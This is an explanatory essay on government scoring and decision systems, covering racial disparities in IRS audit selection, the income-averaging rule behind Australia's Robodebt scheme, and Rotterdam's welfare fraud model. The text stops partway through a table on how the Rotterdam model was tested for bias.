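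Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) had access to the tax records themselves for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, which the Quarterly Journal of Economics published in 2025. For tax year 2014, the IRS picked 780,627 of about 148 million individual returns for audit, or 0.53%. For tax year 2021, it was about 0.3% (Sahadi 2026, *What are your chances of being audited*). The IRS uses many selection methods, from simple rules to statistical risk scores, and keeps the details secret so that taxpayers can't adjust their returns to avoid attention.

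### A credit that is cheap to check

In recent years, at least 40% of individual tax audits have been of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment that tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a worker owes, the government pays the difference. In 2014 the maximum was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more, so the size of a claim depends heavily on who counts as a child. The child must be related to the claimant and live with them for more than half the year, and tie-breaker rules apply when two people qualify to claim the same child. About a quarter of EITC spending is paid in error, and many observers blame the rules.

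Most audits by the IRS division that handles refundable credits start with a program called the Dependent Database. It compares returns with outside records, such as child-support orders and a file linking newborns to their parents, and gives suspicious returns a risk score. The program accounted for 81% of the division's audits in fiscal 2022, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

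The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of earned income tax credit (EITC) claimants by post. It sends a letter asking for proof, for instance that a child lived at the claimant's address, and usually holds back the refund until the audit is settled. If the claimant doesn't reply, it generally refuses the credit. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost in examiners' time at $23.09 per audit, compared with $369.70 for EITC returns with substantial business income, where an examiner may have to check records such as a builder's invoices.

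### Three returns and three rankings

Suppose the IRS can examine only one of three returns, all claiming the EITC. Rosa, a shop assistant, has probably made a small mistake. Dana, a cleaner, claims two nephews who may not have lived with her long enough to count. Ed, a self-employed builder, may have left out income that would disqualify him.

| | Chance of any error | Underreported tax if wrong | Part that is overclaimed credit | Expected underreporting | Expected overclaimed credit |
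|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 90% | $300 | $100 | $270 | $90 |
| Dana | 60% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Ed | 50% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

A program designed to find the returns most likely to contain an error picks Rosa. One designed to find the most dollars underreported picks Ed, and one designed to find only overclaimed refundable credits picks Dana. All three could have identical data and predict equally well, and testing any of them against its own objective would find nothing wrong.

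### Estimating race from names and places

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so it can't look up whether it audits one racial group more than others. Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black, applying Bayes' rule in a standard way.

A hypothetical taxpayer has a first name that is four times as common among Black people as among others, and a surname that is twice as common. Black people are also three times as likely as others to live in her neighbourhood. About 12.2% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds that she is Black are 0.122/0.878, or 0.139. Multiplying by 4, 2 and 3 gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% probability that she is Black.

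The multiplication is valid only if names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. They probably are related, but using neighbourhood alone barely changed the results.

Elzayn and colleagues still had to decide how to count her, given a probability of 77%. They used two methods, one that should give too low an estimate and one that should give too high an estimate. An invented example with two towns of 1,000 taxpayers shows why.

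| | Black taxpayers | Their tax audits | Other taxpayers | Their tax audits | Rate for the whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 4 | 800 | 8 | 1.2% |
| South | 800 | 24 | 200 | 4 | 2.8% |

The true audit rates are 2.8% for Black taxpayers and 1.2% for others, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. A researcher who knows only each town's racial make-up and overall audit rate can't observe these rates directly. One method counts every northerner as 20% Black and every southerner as 80% Black, and uses those percentages as weights when averaging audit rates. It estimates rates of 2.48% for Black taxpayers and 1.52% for others, a gap of only 0.96 points, because it treats everyone in a town alike even though Black residents have the higher rate.

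The other method draws a straight line through the two towns' audit rates and extends it to towns with no Black residents and with only Black residents. The rate rises by 1.6 points as the Black share rises from 20% to 80%, so the line implies a gap of 1.6/0.6, or about 2.7 points. This is too high because southerners of either race have a higher audit rate than northerners of the same race, and the method counts that regional difference as part of the racial gap.

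The true disparity lies between the two estimates if two patterns hold. First, Black taxpayers are audited more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. Second, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are audited more often. Elzayn and colleagues checked this on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include race. Both patterns held for taxpayers overall and for EITC claimants. For people who don't claim the credit, the second pattern was uncertain.

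In the national data, the low method estimated audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The high method estimated a gap of 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others. Sampling error is tiny with 148 million returns, so the width of this range mostly reflects the uncertainty in inferring race from names and addresses.

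### Changing only the objective

Only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' main breakdown arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits claimants of every race more often. Among EITC claimants alone, the IRS selected Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. It chooses these cases almost entirely by computer, without race as an input, so deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause.

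Black claimants underreported more on average, but this does not fully explain their higher audit rate, because they were audited more often than other claimants who underreported by similar amounts.

Elzayn and colleagues then tested the objective. They pooled 71,878 returns that the IRS had examined at random between 2010 and 2014, and took the EITC claims among them. They simulated which claims four programs would choose if each selected 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate for EITC claimants. Two programs predicted errors from information available before an audit, and two, called oracles, were given the actual errors. Because the IRS had closely examined every return in the sample, the researchers knew what each audit would have found.

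| How the returns are chosen | Tax audit rate, Black claimants | Tax audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's real choices, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreporting, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Choosing returns by total underreported tax instead of overclaimed credits reverses the racial gap in audits, so that Black claimants are audited less often than others. Examiners found a wrongly claimed dependant on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of others', by the method that gives the lower estimate of the gap. One likely cause is that the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. Large amounts of hidden business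 income, by contrast, were disproportionately on other claimants' returns. Because credits are capped and hidden income isn't, a program that ranks returns by total missing tax selects those with large hidden incomes first.

The IRS's formula is secret, so its objective may differ from that of the simulated credit programs, but there is good circumstantial evidence that the two are the same. According to government documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The program that predicted overclaimed credits also came close to reproducing the real gap, and the returns that the IRS selected tended to score highly on it.

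The objective doesn't explain the whole gap. The credit oracle produces a gap of 1.08 points, while the real one was 1.96. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that uneven prediction errors may account for some of the difference. For example, birth records more often lack the father's name for children on Black taxpayers' returns, which makes it harder to confirm a father's claim.

### What the other objective would cost

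Tax audits selected using the program that predicted all underreporting would find an average of $10,164 in underreported tax, 71% more than the $5,952 for the program that predicted overclaimed credits. They would also cost far more, about $345 each instead of $33 at the average costs above, because the share of selected returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. With roughly 410,000 tax audits of EITC claimants a year, the IRS would spend about $130 million more on examiners' time and find about $1.7 billion more in underreported tax, though it might not collect all of it.

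This choice looks easy only if the IRS can hire the examiners it would need. On a fixed budget, the money for 1,000 of the cheaper audits would pay for about 97 of the more expensive ones, which on these averages would find about $1 million instead of $6 million. Elzayn and colleagues report that their main pattern still holds when the selection takes costs into account, and they expect the IRS would have to examine fewer EITC returns in the short term. When they held the share of business returns fixed, the program aimed at all underreporting selected more Black taxpayers than before, but still fewer than the IRS did.

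The experiment shows a proxy-target mismatch if the purpose of audits is to collect the tax people owe, because a program can become very good at finding overclaimed credits and still miss larger sums on other returns. Someone who thinks the purpose is to protect the EITC from abuse could reply that the program works as intended. That view has some historical basis, since the heavy checking of EITC claims dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted stricter enforcement to preserve the credit's funding. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritise overclaimed credits over other underreporting.

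A useful way to check a selection program is to rerun it with a different objective, keeping the returns and the number of tax audits the same. Officials can then see what their choice of objective gives up, and for whom. They then have to defend the choice or change it, rather than treat it as a technical detail.

### Chances, dollars and dollars per dollar

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) examines the same issue across incomes, using the random sample to study who bears the burden of tax audits. Higher earners misreport more often and by larger amounts on average. Yet in 2014 the lowest earners were audited at a higher rate than every other group except people earning nearly $1 million.

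The IRS has traditionally predicted whether a return is wrong. Black and colleagues counted a return as wrong if it understated the tax by more than $200, and tried replacing simple models with more flexible ones. Accuracy improved, but the audit burden shifted further from high earners, who owed most of the missing tax, to middle earners. Predicting the size of the error instead shifted audits towards high earners and found significantly more money.

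Black and colleagues also simulated a program that maximised the return on each dollar of examiners' time. It chose lower-income taxpayers almost exclusively, even when it predicted the amounts owed. Examining Dana should find $3,000 for about $23, or $130 per dollar spent, while examining Ed should find $10,000 for about $370, or $27 per dollar. Ranking by return per dollar therefore puts Dana first again, although the government would gain more from examining Ed.

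Boning and co-authors seem to have found the opposite. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *IRS staffing cuts will reduce revenues driving deficits higher*, an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners raises more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. But the two results measure different things. Black and colleagues ranked individual returns, counting only examiners' time as the cost and only the error on that return as the gain. The $12 and $5 figures measure how revenue changes when the IRS spends more on auditing a whole income group. If an audit makes someone report more honestly in later years, for example, revenue rises but the error on the original return stays the same. An official who asks for "return on investment" could therefore get either answer, depending on what the programmer counts.

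### Why the random sample matters

None of these comparisons would have been possible with the IRS's ordinary audits, although there were more than ten times as many. Ordinary audits show what examiners found on returns that already looked suspicious, and nobody knows what they would have found on the rest. A model trained on these audits learns where officials have looked before. If the IRS rarely examined builders like Ed, its records would contain little evidence that it should examine more of them.

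Errors in the records can also reinforce themselves. The IRS tries to keep its no-change rate, the share of audits that find nothing to correct, low because it takes a low rate as a sign that it is leaving honest people alone. But GAO found that when a claimant doesn't reply to the IRS's letters and loses the refund, the IRS counts this as a change, as if it had found an error. Between fiscal 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the Dependent Database's cases closed because the claimant didn't reply.

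Suppose two types of return, X and Y, are each wrong half of the time, and the IRS examines 100 of each by post. Ten people with type X returns and 40 with type Y returns don't reply. Everyone who replies and has a correct return can prove it, so 45 type X cases end without a change, but only 30 type Y cases do. People with type Y returns now appear more likely to cheat. The IRS plans future audits on the assumption that results will resemble past ones, so it may examine more type Y returns, get more non-replies and record more errors.

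GAO recommended calculating the no-change rate with and without these cases. Leaving them out gives the correct rate of 50% for both types in the example. In practice, people who know they are in the wrong may be less likely to reply, so leaving them out could make type Y look more honest than it is. IRS officials told GAO that past research did not suggest that many of the people who failed to reply were eligible for the credit. They also said that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, but that counting a missing reply as an error overstates non-compliance about equally for Black and other taxpayers.

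A random sample breaks this loop because past suspicions don't determine who is in it. It is probably the closest a tax authority can get to ground truth, though examiners still miss things. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS nearly doubles its estimate of individual underreporting, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, to allow for errors its examiners missed. In a pilot study, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally found different problems from the usual examiners when both looked at the same returns. Missed errors probably matter little for comparisons among EITC claimants, but they suggest that Black and colleagues' figures understate what the highest earners owe.

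The sample also burdens the taxpayers in it. An examiner goes through almost every line of the return, and the taxpayer has to produce the paperwork even though nobody suspects anything. Low earners may be waiting for a refund to pay the rent. The sample covered around 14,000 returns a year, or roughly one taxpayer in 10,000. The IRS also gives up the money that its examiners could have found by pursuing likelier cases. These are reasons to keep the sample small and treat the people in it well, but without it the IRS would have no independent way to check how well it chooses its other audits.

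### The shrinking sample

The IRS has cut the sample heavily since the years that Elzayn and colleagues studied, which it blames on declining resources.

| Tax year | Approximate sample | How the IRS chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | At random within groups of similar returns |
| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 a year | The same |
| 2018 | 4,000 | The same |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half in the traditional way, half with AI models |
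| 2020 | 1,500 | With AI models |
| 2021 | 4,000 | With AI models |

A sample chosen with the help of AI models can still be representative. For 1,500 of the 2021 returns, the IRS used predictions to sort returns into groups and then drew at random from each group, so every return had a chance of selection. If the IRS records that chance, it can correct for it by counting a return with a one-in-1,000 chance as 1,000 returns. The other 2,500 were returns that the models marked as likely to produce a large change in tax. Auditing them may raise more money, but it can't reveal much about mistakes that the models don't detect.

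The number of EITC returns in the sample has fallen from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500. If a quarter of claims are wrong, a simple random sample of 2,500 estimates that share to within about 1.7 percentage points, and a sample of 500 to within about 3.8. The smaller sample is a bigger problem for repeating the test of objectives, which depends on the few returns that each program would choose. If a program chose 1.45% of the EITC returns, five years of samples at the old size would provide about 180 of them. At the new size they would provide about 36, too few to estimate differences by race with much precision.

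IRS officials have considered supplementing the random sample with results from ordinary tax audits. This would add many more cases, but it would also reintroduce the selection bias that random sampling is meant to avoid. GAO found in 2024 that the IRS had adopted the new sampling method without a plan for evaluating it. The IRS agreed with GAO's recommendations.

### The IRS's response

The IRS began its own research into the findings on race in January 2023. That June it reported interim results that confirmed a disparity, and it named outdated models and weak data on where children live as possible causes. It later agreed to all six recommendations in GAO's report on refundable credits, which had also found that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores varied by sex and dated from 2001. The IRS was testing a new scoring model and judging it by the revenue from the resulting audits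 as well as the no-change rate.

Some newer IRS models for choosing which business returns to audit train on current returns instead of past audits, according to Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs*. This keeps them from copying earlier choices, but they may flag returns that are unusual but correct. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), therefore advises the IRS to use audit results to monitor and improve the models.

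The IRS will have fewer audit results to use. About a third of its revenue agents and tax examiners left between January 2025 and January 2026, according to TIGTA (2026). In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials warn that fewer audits may leave them without enough data to train new models or retrain old ones when the law changes. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model for prioritising returns, because there might be nobody to examine the returns it selected.

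The IRS is expanding its use of AI. Its inventory listed 126 uses in June 2025 and 225 by December. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported on five high-impact systems that help select cases. Two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, and four had no record of data testing. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* also reports that staff said they had done the tests but had not documented them in a standard way. The IRS promised to complete the impact assessments by November 2026.

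The estimated share of refundable credits paid in error rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, according to *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026). The IRS relies on the random sample for such estimates, so part of the rise could be chance. If each figure came from 500 returns, the 4.6-point difference would be only about 1.7 standard errors. This is a rough guide at best, because the real calculation covers several credits and counts dollars rather than returns.

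Treasury officials pointed to a different figure, telling Reuters that enforcement revenue had risen by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026 (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald). Audits often take years to bring in money, so much of that revenue may have come from cases that examiners opened before the job cuts.

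## Australia's Robodebt and the limits of complaints as a warning

The IRS records an unanswered letter as an error by the taxpayer. Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, went further from 2015 by using a computer program to estimate recipients' past earnings and telling them to repay benefits unless they could show that the estimate was wrong. The scheme, known as Robodebt, affected 433,000 people, and the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023).

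Recipients could complain, ask for a review and go to a tribunal. Some did, and many of them won, but the scheme ran until 2019.

### How averaging created a debt

Under Australian law, an unemployment benefit depends on what the recipient earns each fortnight. Someone with no wages in a fortnight can receive the full rate, even if she earned a good salary earlier in the year.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program instead took a person's income for the year from tax office records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the average with the earnings she had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked her to prove that she had not under-reported. If she couldn't, it demanded the money back.

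Suppose Mia earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December 2016, or A$26,000 in total. She then lost her job and spent January to June 2017 on Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit at the time, truthfully reporting no wages. Under that year's income test, the first A$104 of fortnightly income did not affect the benefit. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above that by 60 cents.

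| Each fortnight from January to June | Under the law | Under averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction on income from A$104 to A$254 | A$0 | A$75.00 |
| Reduction on income above A$254 | A$0 | A$447.60 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$522.60 |

The supposed overpayment comes to A$6,793.80 over 13 fortnights, nearly all the benefit Mia received. The department also assumed that overpayments were the recipient's fault and added a 10% recovery fee, so she would get a bill for A$7,473 even though she owes nothing.

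The program's arithmetic is correct, as it was for the 38 speeding tickets in one minute, but the rule is wrong. For everyone in Mia's position, it can only overstate income during the claim, because wages from before the claim raise the average. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but they seldom need unemployment benefit. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, writes in The Conversation that it suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

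According to Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the average covered the period on the employer's tax record, which could be shorter than a year. If Mia's employer had reported that she left in December, averaging over that period would have given the right answer. Averaging would still have given the wrong answer for a casual worker whose hours changed from one fortnight to the next.

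Averages can be a reasonable way to decide whose file to look at. Before Robodebt, the department matched its data with the tax office's, picked the files with the largest discrepancies, and had an officer review them by hand. The officer often asked the employer for details, and in Mia's case one pay record would have settled the matter. Robodebt dropped this review and treated the discrepancy as proof of a debt unless the recipient could rebut it. It also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so somebody who got a letter in 2016 might have to find payslips more than five years old.

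### Savings that included false debts

The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching. Savings are a particularly bad measure of a scheme like this because Mia's A$7,473 counts as much as the same sum recovered from somebody who hid wages. The department could increase its savings by issuing more false debts, and an official who found and removed them would have made the scheme look worse.

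If the scheme was meant to recover benefits that people should not have received, this is a proxy-target mismatch. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, on the lengths to which public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

Most of the forecast savings never materialised. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister quotes the royal commission's estimate that running, suspending and unwinding the scheme cost A$971 million, for a net cost of A$565 million. The difference implies savings of about A$406 million, less than a quarter of what the government had forecast for the package.

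TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the amount recovered at A$1.76 billion, but this must be closer to the amount demanded, since the same article puts the government's repayments at a little over A$720 million. Neither the savings nor the costs include the harm to people who received the letters. The royal commission found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

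### Warnings inside the government

In December 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

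By the end of 2016, critics had said publicly that averaging was inaccurate and perhaps unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 but treated the trouble largely as a problem with how recipients experienced the new system. A clearer letter would have helped Mia understand the demand, but it would still have demanded money she didn't owe.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, also opened a system audit, which examined the scheme itself and not just individual debts. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with law and policy, after which it resumed.

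The Ombudsman had seen the 2014 advice, but according to the royal commission, officials falsely said that the advice concerned an earlier proposal, which they had since revised. The anti-corruption commission found that one official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It made its findings against the two officials on the balance of probabilities and found that four other people it investigated had not acted corruptly. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

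An investigator can rely less on an agency's honesty by recalculating some debts from employers' pay records. If the results differ from the agency's figures, the reason the agency gives for changing its legal position doesn't matter much.

### The tribunal decisions

People who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered government decisions on their merits. At the first stage, the tribunal heard social security cases in private, usually without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second hearing. Both sides had to attend, and the tribunal usually published its decision.

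In March 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving tribunal member, ruled that an average of tax office data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He had invited the department to attend and asked it specific legal questions. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful.

Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 first-stage decisions and accepted it in about 114. The department lost on this point about four times out of five, but it never sought a second hearing. It dropped or recalculated the individual debt if the ruling required it and kept using the method for everyone else.

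A first-stage tribunal decision settled only the case at hand, and tribunal members disagreed with each other. The usual way to resolve such a disagreement is to appeal. Carney told the royal commission that the department "rapidly appealed" decisions that threatened a major policy (The New Daily, 2023), but it never did so over Robodebt. The reason given in one May 2018 recommendation against a challenge was that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

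Rough arithmetic shows why losing quietly was attractive to an agency that cared about savings. If the agency demanded a total of A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people, the average debt was about A$4,000. Cancelling 431 average debts would cost about A$1.8 million, while losing at the second stage could have endangered the whole A$1.76 billion.

It also meant that recipients who challenged averaging could not cite earlier challenges, because they had no way to find them and the department did not alert the tribunal to Carney's ruling in later cases. The department's secretary did not receive the adverse decisions, and the official in charge of internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

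Carney could find the fault without a large sample, because every averaged debt relied on the same inference and one careful reading of the law was enough to reject it. The tribunal worked well as a check on the rule, but good evidence was wasted because nothing obliged the department to apply the tribunal's findings to later cases.

### What an appeal rate can tell an agency

The tribunal figures don't show how many debts were false. The 431 adverse decisions equal about 0.1% of the people affected, which would be the error rate only if everyone who stayed silent owed the money. The tribunal questioned averaging in 79% of the cases where it ruled on the point, but people who went to the tribunal may not have been typical.

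Two debt schemes can have identical appeal records but very different error rates. In a hypothetical example, each scheme sends out 100,000 debt notices, only people with false debts appeal, and every appeal succeeds. The error rates can still differ, because the share of people with false debts who appeal may be larger in one scheme than in the other.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| False debts | 2,000 | 80,000 |
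| Share of people with false debts who appeal | 50% | 1.25% |
| Successful appeals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful appeals per 100 notices | 1 | 1 |

A few ordinary obstacles can produce a figure as low as Scheme B's 1.25%. Suppose one person in five suspects that the calculation is wrong, a quarter of those people can still find their payslips, and a quarter of that group know how to appeal and have the time and confidence to do it. Then 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0125, or 1.25%.

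An outsider can infer from the 1,000 successful appeals only that at least 1% of the notices were wrong. To estimate the error rate, the agency needs to know how likely a person with a false debt is to appeal, and it can't learn that from the appeals. Trends over time have the same weakness. If scheme B halved its false debts to 40,000 but also explained its method better, so that 2.5% of people with false debts appealed instead of 1.25%, it would still lose 1,000 appeals.

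Australians also faced obstacles to challenging their debts, though nobody has measured them this precisely. Ms Masterton, a recipient who fought her debt, told the royal commission that she still did not know how or why the department had raised it, according to another report in The New Daily (2023). Sheehy and Ng write in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* that recipients who were unaware of the automation assumed that people had calculated and checked the debts. Social security applications to the tribunal are free, so a fee was probably not the main obstacle there. But hiring a lawyer or taking a day off work costs money, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman acknowledges in *Learning from merits review* (2024) that people may lack the resources, capacity or knowledge to seek a review.

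An agency could avoid this problem by checking a random sample of notices, as the IRS does with tax returns. Checking just 400 of scheme B's notices against pay records would put its error rate at 80%, give or take about four percentage points.

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a program that issued fraud findings against people claiming unemployment benefit, often without human involvement. The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the program had decided alone and found that about 93% did not involve fraud. The cases were not a random sample, so the program's other decisions may have had a different error rate. But the review did not depend on claimants coming forward, and the agency had little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

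Australia has no equivalent figure. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, advised that aspects of averaging broke the law. The government then cancelled every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging and promised to refund the money. This was simpler and fairer than asking each person to prove their case again, but it means nobody knows how many of the 433,000 people owed nothing, how many owed less than the department demanded, and how many owed the full amount.

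### Compensation and reform

The Federal Court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million in June 2021. After the royal commission revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigators, the recipients' lawyers appealed and won a further A$475 million in compensation, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. *New robodebt class action settlement*, by Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, says that the first payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027.

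According to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 of the roughly 450,000 people the scheme affected registered for a share of the settlement. Not all of the others were eligible, but the agency had notified eligible people by post, email or text message, and the average payment was A$3,800. If many eligible people still did not come forward, it is hard to treat silence after a debt notice as agreement.

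The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made several recommendations about how bad news is passed on. It recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point. It also recommended that agency heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

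In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal. The new tribunal's president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. It can refer an important case to a senior panel, and most other members must then consider the panel's rulings. Kyrou, a judge, thinks these powers would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017.

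That seems plausible, but he concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle the case. The new powers also still depend on somebody applying for a review, and an agency can disagree with a published ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that in October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced it would review debts affected by a different method, income apportionment, using its own reading of the law, although a tribunal decision in August had cast doubt on that reading. At least this time the department stated its position publicly, which gives people something to challenge.

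Sheehy and Ng propose a more radical change, in which a program could approve a benefit by itself but a human would have to review every decision against a claimant, whether or not the claimant objected. At an hour each, reviewing 433,000 debts would take about 250 people one year. The reviewers would need pay records and permission to question the method, because they would have approved Mia's debt if they had checked only that the program divided by 26 correctly.

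Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The royal commission recommended that the government consider creating one, with business rules and algorithms published so that outside experts could examine them, and consider setting up a body to monitor automated systems. Publication would have been unusually effective for Robodebt, since a welfare lawyer can understand "divide the year's income by 26" without technical training.

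Drafting guidance has changed faster than legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) states that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions. This should make it harder to start a scheme without asking whether it is lawful, but it would not guarantee accuracy. If parliament authorised income averaging, Mia's bill would be lawful but still based on income she never had.

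On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome, and would let humans override that outcome. The government is reportedly unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards (Kate Chaney MP, 2026). OPAX's tracking page for the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), records no stage after 7 September.

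Agencies are automating other decisions too. Since November 2025 the health department has used a mandatory tool to set how much funded support older people can get at home, and human assessors cannot override it. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The tool could be nearly always right or usually wrong, and the number of requests cannot show which unless somebody also reassesses a random sample of people who did not ask for a review.

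## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

People can challenge a decision only if they suspect something is wrong with it. Somebody with a working copy of the program behind the decision can look for errors without waiting for complaints. Journalists obtained such a copy from the Dutch city of Rotterdam, which had used the program to choose welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Amsterdam was meanwhile building a similar program, which it hoped would be fair, and let the same journalists test it.

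Lighthouse Reports (2023), the investigative newsroom behind both projects, made more than 100 public records requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model. Rotterdam refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but the file that generated the charts contained the real records, without names. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, adds that most municipalities disclose less than Rotterdam did, whether deliberately or by accident.

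### How Rotterdam scored people

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. Between 2017 and 2021 the city ranked them with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while investigators visited others at home, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. Even a small mistake could cost someone part or all of their benefit.

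The model used 315 facts about each person, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. These included age, gender, languages, money problems and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions leading to a number. For example, the questions might be whether a woman was under 30, then whether she had children, then how long she had lived at her address. During training, each new tree corrected mistakes left by the earlier ones. The program combined the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Because later questions depended on earlier answers, having a child could raise one person's score a lot and barely affect another's.

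The trees learned from the records of roughly 12,700 people whom the city had investigated and labelled as fraud or no fraud. The city had picked some of them at random, some because of anonymous tips, and some because they belonged to a group it was looking into, such as young men in one neighbourhood. As with the IRS's ordinary tax audits, the records partly reflected whom officials had chosen to investigate. About half the people in the training data had a fraud label, compared with 21% of those investigated at random. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age was by far the most important of the 315 inputs, and younger people got higher scores.

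The label "fraud" was also imprecise. Rotterdam said that recipients must report changes in their finances or living situation, and that it wanted to find such changes quickly so that nobody received too much or too little for long. Somebody who forgot to report a new flatmate could therefore get the same label as somebody who hid a salary.

In the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If that means it found 50% more cases, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 cases instead of 210, and the other 685 people would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the model would find 105 extra cases, but the gain is small for a system that sends investigators into people's homes.

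### Changing one trait at a time

Braun and colleagues tested the model for bias in two ways, counting anyone with a score in the top 10% as flagged. They first compared real groups in the training data, such as parents and people without children. A model that flags the same share of each group satisfies statistical parity.

A gap between groups can have many causes. If the women in the data were younger than the men, for example, the model might flag more women because of their age. The reporters therefore made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and left everything else the same. Any difference between the two sets of scores then came from gender.

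| Trait | Real groups compared | Only the trait changed |
|---|---|---|
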